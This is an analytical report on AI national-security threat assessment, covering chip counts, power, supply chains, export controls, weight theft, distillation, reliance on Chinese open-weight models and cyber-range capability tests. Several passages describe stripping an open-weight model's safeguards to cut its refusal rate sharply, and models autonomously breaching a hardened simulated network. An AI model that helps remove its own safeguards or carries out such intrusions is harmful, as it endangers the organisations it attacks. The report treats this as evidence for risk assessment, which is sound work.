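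A threat assessment can count chips by user or by location, and the right choice depends on the threat. Counting by user is better for estimating how capable a rival's next model could be, because a model trained in Thailand is as capable as the same model trained in Beijing. Location is more useful for judging exposure to floods, missiles or power cuts. Adding the two counts together would include the chips in Malaysia twice.

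Counting by user is harder. Garcia Herrero estimates, based on known owners and tenants, that 32% of the operating data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the figure would be 63%, and no public data narrow the range. She suggests watching rental prices for AI chips, Malaysia's server imports, American license approvals and canceled leases for early signs of the rule's effects. Because existing services have a grace period, the full effect will not show before 2027.

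Even a perfect list of tenants would leave some cases unresolved. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that this practice helps Chinese models spread. If a Brazilian company runs a Chinese open-weight model in an American-owned data center, the customer test would not seem to apply, because no Chinese company is renting the compute. An analyst worried about Chinese military computing could ignore this case. An analyst worried about dependence on Chinese software would need to record it, but probably under models rather than in the compute total.

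### Electric power as a limit

Threat lists often use "power" to cover both a shortage of electricity for planned data centers and an interruption of supply to existing ones. A shortage slows construction over several years, and the remedy is more power plants and transmission lines. An interruption can shut down running machines within seconds, so the owner needs backup generators and spare transformers. A single rating for the domain would not distinguish between the two problems.

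The International Energy Agency estimated that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity worldwide in 2024. The United States accounted for about 45% of this (roughly 185 terawatt-hours, or around 4% of its electricity consumption) and China for about 25% (roughly 105 terawatt-hours, or around 1% of its consumption). The agency expected annual demand from data centers to grow by about 240 terawatt-hours in the United States and 175 in China by 2030.

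China also has far more generating capacity. At the end of 2024 it had about 3,350 gigawatts, against roughly 1,200 in the United States. It added around 430 gigawatts that year, while American companies added about 49. China's advantage is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because most of its new capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce far less than their maximum. But it added more than a third of total American capacity in one year, so it is unlikely to run out of electricity for data centers soon.

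National power totals are less useful for judging whether a particular project can go ahead, since a data center needs a connection at its own site. The American Security Project, a think tank, considers power the most significant constraint on data center construction. Its report *Securing the Stack* (2026) says that about 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill in May 2026. That figure is a better indicator of a shortage than the size of the grid, although companies often plan more sites than they intend to build. Connection waits for new sites and delivery times for large transformers would also be worth tracking.

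American AI developers can buy the best chips but often wait for electricity, while Chinese developers have plenty of electricity but too few advanced chips. An extra gigawatt of power would therefore do more for AI in Virginia than in Inner Mongolia.

Protecting data centers against interruptions can also make a shortage worse. The American Security Project recommends more spare capacity, and the strongest form of redundancy duplicates an entire system, including its power, cooling and AI hardware. Operators can also keep standby systems hundreds of miles away in case a disaster disables a region. These measures require more buildings and electricity in a country that already has trouble connecting its planned data centers to the grid.

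### Attacks and grid failures

On March 1, 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guard struck three Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The American Security Project calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers capable of running AI. According to Iranian state media, the strikes were meant to find out whether the sites hosted American military and intelligence work. The attack shows that at least one government is able and willing to hit commercial data centers, which matters for the sites that American companies are building in partner countries. An assessor can't estimate how often to expect such attacks from one day of strikes.

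In the United States, the known attackers have been less powerful. Protesters and anti-AI groups have attacked generators and other power equipment outside data centers, and intelligence agencies have warned that such attacks could escalate. Industry surveys suggest that breaches by insiders are five times as frequent as breaches by outsiders. In another survey, 61% of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to American data centers, up from 40% in 2024. That survey measures fear within the industry, which may have risen faster than the danger. Better evidence is hard to get because data centers have no general duty to report intrusions and rarely do.

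Saboteurs have also attacked electricity supplies directly, as on January 3, 2026, when they cut power to about 45,000 households in southwest Berlin, some for several days. But the largest outages of these two years were not caused by attacks. On April 28, 2025, nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power after a cascade of excessive voltages, and investigators found no sign of a cyberattack. The North Hyde and Virginia incidents began with equipment faults.

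Warning signs preceded the Virginia incident. In September 2025, NERC found that grid operators lacked adequate models and procedures for connecting large data centers. Within months, data centers began disconnecting unexpectedly from the eastern and Texas grids, and operators changed how they model and monitor these facilities. Analysts who classify threats by the asset harmed would put these events under power, although their source is compute.

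Intruders who do no damage are harder to classify. In February 2024 American officials reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had maintained access to American communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years. The group, known as Volt Typhoon, spent ten months inside the municipal utility of Littleton, Massachusetts. The officials concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt services in a conflict. A list of threats should include the case even though nobody lost electricity, because it is evidence of both capability and intent.

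Water does not fit neatly into any of the five domains. A medium-sized data center uses about 110 million gallons a year for cooling, and a large one can use up to 5 million gallons a day. If the cooling fails, the servers have to shut down and may suffer permanent damage. Many of the biggest clusters depend on small municipal utilities with few computer specialists. In November 2023, hackers working for Iran's Revolutionary Guard forced a small utility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, to run its system by hand. The American Security Project notes that there has been little research on the security of data centers' water supplies. An assessor could widen "electric power" to "utilities", which would at least make somebody responsible for assessing water security.

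### One chip from mine to server

The Nvidia H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory, passes through many companies before anyone can use it. Nvidia's engineers design the circuits. A factory then prints them on silicon wafers, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which projects patterns with light of a very short wavelength, for the finest features. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. A packaging plant joins six of these stacks to the processor, close enough for data to move between them very quickly. Finally, an assembler installs several H200s in a server with circuit boards, cooling and network connections. The processor is mostly silicon, but the surrounding equipment needs other materials, such as gallium for lasers and power electronics.

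The gallium figure in the table below comes from the US Geological Survey. The shares for lithography, fabrication, memory and packaging are common industry estimates.

| Step | Concentration |
|---|---|
| Minerals | China produced about 99% of the world's primary gallium in 2024 |
| Design | Nvidia designs most of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google's own chips account for about a fifth; Huawei will produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI |
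| Lithography | ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC, based in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory |
| Packaging | TSMC does most of the advanced packaging for AI chips |
| Servers | Taiwanese manufacturers assemble most AI servers; the American Security Project names Chinese suppliers of circuit boards, optical parts and liquid cooling |

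A high market share does not always mean that a supplier is hard to replace. Gallium is a byproduct of refining aluminum ore, and several countries stopped producing it because Chinese gallium was cheaper. They could start again within a few years if prices stayed high. An EUV machine depends on decades of work by ASML and its specialized suppliers, so a competitor would need much longer to build one. An assessor should therefore record, next to each market share, how long it would take to replace the supplier.

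A list of factories can also make a country look more self-sufficient than it is. TSMC began producing Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona in October 2025, but the United States could not yet package them, so they still had to go to Taiwan.

### Interruption, coercion and tampering

People who call a supply chain "insecure" may mean that deliveries could stop by accident, that a government could stop them on purpose, or that someone could tamper with the goods. Evidence of one of these risks is often poor evidence of another.

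To assess accidental interruption, an analyst needs to know how much each step can produce, how large the stocks are and how quickly other suppliers could expand. The motives of the companies or governments involved hardly matter. Epoch AI used statistics on what each industry buys from others to trace where chips go, and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The estimate covers chips throughout the economy, including those in cars and phones, so it is a better guide to general economic damage than to effects on AI. It still helps correct American reports that list only US dependence on others.

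Coercion requires a government that controls a step in the supply chain and is willing to use that control, so the best evidence is past behavior. In October 2025 China announced global export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and many electronic components. The next month it agreed to suspend them and to license exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users. In return, the United States suspended for a year a rule extending its export restrictions to more Chinese companies, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). Each government had used its control of supplies to win a concession from the other. Garcia Herrero expects the effect of the November 2026 chip rule to depend partly on talks before the current trade truce ends on January 10, 2027, because China's control of critical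 minerals still gives it great leverage.

Market share alone is a poor indicator of coercion. Dutch and South Korean companies control steps that would be at least as hard to replace as Chinese gallium, but American analysts rarely worry that either country's government will cut off the United States. Better indicators are new licensing requirements, delayed approvals and public threats. An unexplained slowdown at customs may also be significant, since a government can restrict exports without announcing it.

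Tampering doesn't change the flow of goods, so it won't show up in trade figures. An attacker could hide a surveillance device in a component, or a way to disable the component later. The American Security Project points out that data centers buy cooling controllers, building management systems and fire suppression controls from a few vendors whose own supply chains are hard to trace, and that American technology companies regularly buy important server parts from China. These purchases create an opportunity for tampering, but to show that anyone has used it, investigators would need to examine the parts or detect suspicious behavior in them. A part's country of origin can at best help investigators decide what to inspect first.

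A remedy for one supply chain threat can worsen another. A buyer worried about interruption might add a second supplier in another country, which would also make it harder for any one government to coerce the buyer. But each new supplier is another company that could tamper with the product and that the buyer would have to inspect.

Chips stored in a warehouse can blur the boundary between supply chains and compute. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had allowed only limited imports to the mainland. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so this stock was nearly as large as Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. Under the rule that a chip becomes compute once it is in a rack, none of it counted as Chinese compute, but a decision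 in Beijing could change that within weeks. Such stocks are best reported on a separate line rather than added to the 879,000 approved chips, since the same chip could appear in both figures.

### How export controls affect a rival

Export controls are meant to reduce the computing power available to a rival, but they also give the rival a reason to build a supply chain that the controls can't reach. American controls on chips for China appear to have had both effects.

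There is good evidence that export controls on advanced chips have limited China's computing power. According to Epoch AI, the share of the world's AI compute that Chinese companies own through legal purchases has fallen over time. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (Egan, 2025, *Global Compute and National Security*). In November 2026, users reported that DeepSeek had begun capping free use and cutting off long conversations, which Lim attributes to scarce computing power (2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). The new remote-access rule probably didn't cause these limits, because existing services still had their 90 days and Chinese developers tend to answer users from data centers at home. The limits suggest that chips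 were already scarce inside China.

Chinese chips cannot yet fill the gap. According to Garcia Herrero, the leading chips from Huawei and Cambricon perform 55% to 75% below Nvidia's H100, which was introduced in 2022. Both firms also have to compete with phone and car companies for limited capacity at SMIC, China's main manufacturer of advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory chips, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

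There is also substantial evidence that controls have encouraged a separate supply chain. Egan reports that China is investing close to $100 billion through a state fund for the chip industry. After the United States tightened controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power as measured by rated speeds, which Epoch AI cautions may differ from performance in practice.

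It is harder to say how much of this the controls caused. China already wanted its own chip industry in 2014, when it set up its chip fund, eight years before the United States imposed broad controls on AI chips. Huawei's lead over Nvidia within China reflects both a drop in Nvidia's sales and an increase in Huawei's. Without the controls, the Chinese government would presumably still have subsidized chipmakers, but Chinese AI companies would have had less reason to buy from them.

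Relaxing some US controls did not simply restore China's earlier dependence on American chips. The United States allowed sales of the H20 again in July 2025, and China then restricted imports of it. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China, including the H200, to case-by-case review, and many of those chips ended up in the Hong Kong warehouse. China may have been bargaining, or trying to keep Huawei's customers from switching to a better product.

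An assessor who measures only China's compute would judge the controls a success, while one who tracks the share of that compute made in China would see a growing threat. An assessment should include both measures because they change on different timescales. A ban can reduce a rival's chip purchases within months, but a new supply chain may take a decade to build. Until then, its progress will appear mainly in figures that a compute count leaves out, such as SMIC's capacity, China's output of high-bandwidth memory and the number of working chips its factories get from each wafer.

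## AI models

Even when export controls keep chips from a rival, the rival can still gain from AI trained by others, either by stealing a model or by training its own model on the answers of another. Analysts usually classify this threat under "models", along with two others. A country may come to depend on a rival's models, or a model may enable harm that few people could cause before, such as breaking into a well-protected network for under $200.

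Evidence about one of these threats is of little use for judging the others. Logs of outgoing data may reveal a theft, company records can show how many American companies run Chinese models, and finding out whether a model is good at hacking requires testing it.

### Stolen weights

A RAND report on protecting model weights (2024) explains why thieves would want the weights more than anything else an AI company has. The weights combine the results of all the computing, data and research that went into training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a competitor who wanted to reproduce such a model would have to pay most of that again. A thief who had the weights would need only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the arrangement of its parts, which the weights themselves might reveal. These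 figures are out of date, but a thief would still avoid most of the cost of training.

The researchers also thought that model weights were easier to guard than other secrets. The files took up terabytes, so a company had a fair chance of noticing or blocking an unauthorized copy, whereas an engineer could memorize the architecture. But the company has to catch the copying as it happens, because its own files remain in place afterwards and the thief can run the model in private.

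RAND counted one known leak of a leading model, and arguably two. The public learned of both because copies appeared on the internet. A spy agency would take care to keep its copy off the internet, so the lack of confirmed thefts by governments is weak evidence that none has happened.

The researchers asked experts how feasible each method of attack would be for five grades of attacker, and published rounded averages of the answers. They interviewed 32 people, most of whom commented on only a minority of the methods. This is a reasonable way to rate vulnerability when victims may not know about a theft, but the scores are opinions about what attackers could do rather than counts of actual thefts.

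In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). An assessor could reasonably raise the threat rating because of this testimony, though it doesn't show that anyone has copied a particular model.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar answers. If the answers include step-by-step reasoning, the new model can learn from that too. The developer never has access to the stronger model's weights, and the copy is imperfect. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April 2026 that distilled models only appear to match American ones, at a fraction of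 the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies believe these companies have extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in millions of exchanges since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. Moonshot, for example, allegedly trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

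The law treats theft and distillation differently. Copying weights from a company's servers without permission is a crime in the United States. The agencies call distillation a legitimate and useful technique, but object to Chinese companies using it at this scale in breach of American companies' terms of use. A company would normally have to enforce its terms through a civil lawsuit, which is hard to win against a company in Beijing. Distillers who open fraudulent accounts may break other laws, but those laws cover how they got access, not what they learned.

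Distillation is also harder to spot in progress, because each request can look like ordinary business. According to the advisory, the companies spread requests over several cloud providers, share premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and buy access through gray-market intermediaries known as "transfer stations". The agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage and for unusually heavy use of a subscription. An honest customer with a large project might show the same signs. Because the agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, that customer could get worse answers without explanation.

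Companies can't prevent distillation by securing their weights better, because distillation uses the answers they sell. An assessor should therefore rate distillation and weight theft separately. Theft gives away the whole model at once, while distillation gives a competitor only part of the model's ability but can continue with every new release.

### How much distillation matters

Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). When accusations were made that spring, the Chinese Embassy had instead denied them and said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, TechRadar reports. The officials are right that distillation is a standard technique, as the American agencies concede, but their defense doesn't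 address whether the companies had permission.

It is harder to tell how much of China's progress depends on distillation. The American agencies call it the core of these companies' development strategy, but they infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on nearly 15 trillion tokens, so a few billion distilled tokens would be a tiny share of the data. They could still matter a great deal, because developers often use small sets of excellent answers late in training to teach reasoning and coding.

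The advisory also contains some puzzling details. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Both came out after that period, and R1 was released in January 2025. Later updates to V3 may explain the discrepancy. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had released for free.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The documents are strong evidence that distillation is common, but they don't show how much it contributed to Chinese models' progress.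 It would help to know how quickly a Chinese developer's models improved after American companies cut off its access to their models.

### Dependence on Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The table lists the report's five findings and some of the evidence, drawn from its foreword and from Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The last column classifies each finding by type of threat.

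| Finding | Evidence | Kind of threat |
|---|---|---|
| American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, and much of this use is hard to track | Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository in the past year; three companies described their use | Dependence |
| Cost, customization and performance close to the best models drive adoption | The top American open-weight model came tenth in an independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones | Dependence |
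| Much of China's apparent progress rests on American models and data | The September advisory; a Forbes report that American firms sell Chinese labs about $500 million of training data a year | Loss |
| Beijing uses open weights to make other countries dependent | A State Council order to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence"; state support for loss-making developers; new license terms for some large users | Dependence |
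| The risks are growing | Some models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics; a Zhipu model can build complete cyberattack tools | Dependence and harm |

The best evidence comes from the companies. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US-based providers' servers, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model, so the case supports the claim about tracking particularly well. The 41% figure is weaker evidence because people all over the world use the repository, and a downloaded model may serve millions of customers or none.

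The evidence for the fourth finding includes Chinese institutions' own statements of their aims. Researchers at a state academy described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which wide use of Chinese models leads developers to improve them, which attracts more users. By March 2026, people had made over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen. A national strategy is still difficult to distinguish from ordinary competition, since companies in many countries sell cheaply at first to win customers.

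The committees' chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, are both Republicans, and their report is partly an argument for policies they favor. They recommend barring Chinese models from federal systems and creating an American open-weight program. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* describes a similar appeal from two senior House Republicans. The select committee announced the findings under the headline *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Their advocacy doesn't make the companies' figures wrong, but the chairmen chose three companies as illustrations, so readers can't tell how typical they are. Outsiders also can't check some of the evidence because it is in a classified annex.

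Like Brackett, the chairmen compare the models to Chinese telecommunications equipment. Small American carriers bought network gear from Huawei and ZTE because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen think AI models could be worse, because people can copy them, rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin. DoorDash's answers suggest a smaller problem. The company had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families. It said that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses to different models almost immediately.

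The time needed to replace a model is a better measure of dependence than the number of users, as with suppliers of gallium or lithography machines. An assessor should also record who runs the model, because a Chinese company can cut off a customer who rents access to its servers but can't switch off weights that Airbnb has already downloaded. The company could still stop publishing new versions, and a business that kept using the old one would gradually fall behind its competitors.

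### The case for open weights

Much of the case for open weights also depends on nobody being able to recall a downloaded model. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and no supplier can withdraw the hospital's copy or raise its price. The hospital's engineers can adapt the model to their work, and outside researchers can examine it more closely than a model they can only reach over the internet. A small country that will never train a leading model may depend least on others if it uses open weights.

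Many American critics of Chinese models accept much of this. In September 2026 Congress advanced legislation to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (*Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, The Star, 2026). Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, said the House report was important because it explains the risk of America not competing seriously in this market (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley, 2026).

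American open-weight models would reduce dependence on China but do little about misuse. In tests cited in the House report, altering the Zhipu model reduced its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400. An American model with the same abilities could be just as easy to alter. RAND suggested that developers base the decision to publish a model's weights on whether its risks justify controlling access, which requires a way to measure what the model can do.

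### From test results to a rating

A capability rating usually begins with a written threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Evaluators then build tests to represent these conditions, run the model with its safeguards off, and judge whether the results meet the threshold as written.

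The last step leaves a lot of room for judgment, since OpenAI's definition gives no number for "many" and no standard for "hardened". Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. That is a sensible basis for precautions, but it is a weaker claim than saying the model had reached that level. An assessor who copies the word "Critical" into a government register should also record whether the developer concluded that the model had reached the level or only that it could not rule this out.

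The choice of test affects the rating as well. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, compared that model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

An assessor could cite the first row as proof of a dramatic change, or the last row as proof that experts are still ahead. The difficulty labels are also a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for AI. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so a rating that required passing the "medium" level might miss a model that could already do more damaging things.

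### The Zero Energy test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network for practicing attacks) that represents a company doing sensitive research. Earlier ranges had a weak path for the model to find, but this one had strong protections and no deliberate way in. The models started on a computer connected to the network, without any passwords for it. They had to recover an encoded administrator password that would give them control of the research division's Windows machines.

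Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The results fit the second part of OpenAI's definition better than the first, which refers to "many" real systems, because the test simulated only one company.

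Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 78%. That applies only to this network under these conditions, several of which helped the attacker. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the range had automated protection on its computers but no person or AI responding to alarms. AISI had turned off some of Windows' password protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer ones.

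Other conditions may have made the test harder than a real attack. The simulated company had no employees to trick and no forgotten old machines, and the models had no human hacker to guide them. The range also did not include cloud services, which most real companies rely on. There is no obvious way to correct for all these differences with a single adjustment, so the 100% success rate should not be used in a risk formula as the vulnerability of a typical company. The result is strong evidence that an attacker with one of these models could break into a fairly well-protected network that nobody is watching. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their defenses, which seems reasonable despite the caveats.

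The test also can't show how likely someone is to attack, which depends on who has such a model and what they want. The public uses Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of improper requests in tests where people tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model is therefore harder to misuse when its safeguards are on, even though it is more dangerous without them. Someone who stole its weights could try to remove the safeguards, so a model needs at least two capability ratings, one with safeguards and one without.

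Real incidents can fill part of the gap. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The incident is better evidence of willingness to use AI in attacks than any test could be, but it doesn't show whether the attacker would have failed without the model.

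### How quickly ratings age

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier AISI range, which simulated a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) appeared less than eight months later, on December 1. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, had expected the new range, Zero Energy, to remain unsolved for much longer.

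American intelligence agencies publish their main threat assessment once a year. If an analyst had rated AI hacking in March 2026, when no model had yet completed even the weakly defended cyber range, the rating would have been badly out of date by December, three months before the next assessment.

Open-weight models shorten the time available to respond. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If open-weight models stayed five months behind, one would match GPT-6.2 Astra by about April 2027. A single comparison is weak evidence for a forecast, but it would be unwise to plan on having several years to respond.

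The American think tank CNAS (2026) argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do, not just by how far they trail American ones. This also helps keep ratings from going out of date. A rating based on the gap could stay the same from year to year while both countries' models became able to break into much better-protected networks. The gap is still the right measure for an analyst worried about losing a race.

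Analysts could also issue new ratings after events such as a model passing a test that every earlier one had failed, and record with each rating the model's version, the date and whether its safeguards were on. Tests also go out of date. Two models have now solved Zero Energy every time, so its success rate can't show whether the next model is better. Analysts can still compare time and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, both well over twice the figures for its successor.

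## Alliances

Analysts include alliances in their taxonomies because much of what they count in the other domains belongs to other countries or is located in them. For example, Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean companies control some of the hardest steps in making an AI chip, and the Amazon data centers that Iran struck in March 2026 were in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. Nobody can test an alliance before a crisis the way evaluators test an AI model, by running it repeatedly against the same simulated network.

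Export controls also depend on allies. American officials wanted to keep ASML's EUV lithography machines out of China, but they had to lobby the Dutch government, which has kept ASML from shipping them there since 2019.

An assessor needs to know whether each ally is able and willing to help, much as intelligence analysts ask about an adversary's capability and intent. For allies and adversaries alike, capability is much easier to judge than intent.

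### What Pax Silica has done

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to bring together countries that matter to the AI supply chain. The first signatories were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the American think tank ITIF, puts the total at 25 by August 2026 and reports that 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, so the size of the group depends on how those two are counted.

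The *Pax Silica Declaration*, a founding text of about 500 words, encourages partnerships on everything from refining minerals to building advanced models. Its signatories promise to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, and they "understand the importance" of cooperating to enforce their respective policies on sensitive technologies. The word "export" does not appear in the text. It also has no deadlines, funding commitments or procedure for dealing with a member that does not comply, so a government could sign it without changing anything.

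On November 15, 2026, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which draws on a State Department press release, they agreed on two categories to protect. One is sensitive technologies, including materials and know-how that could give a hostile actor a military advantage. The other is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications systems. They also proposed five working groups. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that none of this creates trade bans or treaty obligations. It is still useful, because governments have to agree on what to control before they can align their controls.

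The ten signatories were the seven founding members plus India, Qatar and the UAE. Neither the Netherlands, home of ASML, nor Taiwan, home of TSMC, signed the agreement on protecting sensitive technologies, although IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) lists the Netherlands among the countries that joined Pax Silica in June.

The American money is hard to trace. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into the Pax Silica Fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), an article based on official records, could not establish how much of this Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. In August the department invited bids for a system to verify AI-related cargo, starting in Panama, and described a commitment of up to $50 million. Applications closed after eight days,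 and the public listing showed total funding of $0. By mid-November the outlet could not confirm that anyone had won the award, though it rightly adds that a failed search of public records does not prove there was no winner. So far there is much more public documentation of Pax Silica's plans than of its actions, although Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, has called it "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy" (IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026)).

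### Counting allied capacity

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates capacity by dividing the technology behind AI into eight layers and comparing China with the United States and its partners in each. It converts market shares for individual products into scores from 0 to 4 and averages these to score each layer. Its "G7+" bloc consists of the G7 countries, the whole European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

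| Layer | United States | Other G7+ | China | Rhodium's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 | China dominant |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 | China leads |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 | G7+ dominant |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | G7+ dominant |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 | Parity |
| Connectivity infrastructure | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 | G7+ slight edge |
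| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 | China dominant |
| Digital applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | G7+ dominant |

On its own, the United States is well ahead of China in cloud infrastructure and applications, about level in semiconductors and AI models, and well behind in the other four layers. Counting its partners makes the biggest difference in semiconductors, where a near tie (0.7 to 0.6) becomes a lead of roughly 3.2 to 0.6. It also turns a large deficit in connectivity, which covers mobile networks and undersea cables, into a small lead. Counting partners changes almost nothing in raw materials, because they also depend on China.

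Adding the American and partner scores is only a rough method. In seven of the eight layers, the three scores sum to 4 or less, which is consistent with each being a market share multiplied by four. The scores for AI models sum to 5.4. That layer covers both how good the models are and how widely people use them, so its scores are probably not simple shares.

Some of the scores also need explaining before anyone uses them in a threat assessment. The semiconductor score averages manufacturing equipment, materials and fabrication. It excludes chip design, so the American score of 0.7 does not reflect Nvidia's main strength. The partners score 0.0 for cloud infrastructure, even though Europe has data centers, because the researchers added up capacity by company rather than location, and American companies own most of the large ones.

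The energy scores can mislead when read separately from the other layers. The researchers estimate that by 2030 China will have enough electricity to run 280 gigawatts of data centers equipped with American hardware, more than the whole G7+ bloc. But Huawei's leading system uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing, which cuts the effective figure to about 110 gigawatts. That would still be enough to match the computing power in the United States, if China could make the chips. TSMC's capacity for chips more advanced than the 7-nanometer generation is over 11 times the entire 7-nanometer capacity of Huawei and SMIC. China's lead in electricity is therefore worth much less as long as the partners' controls on chipmaking hold.

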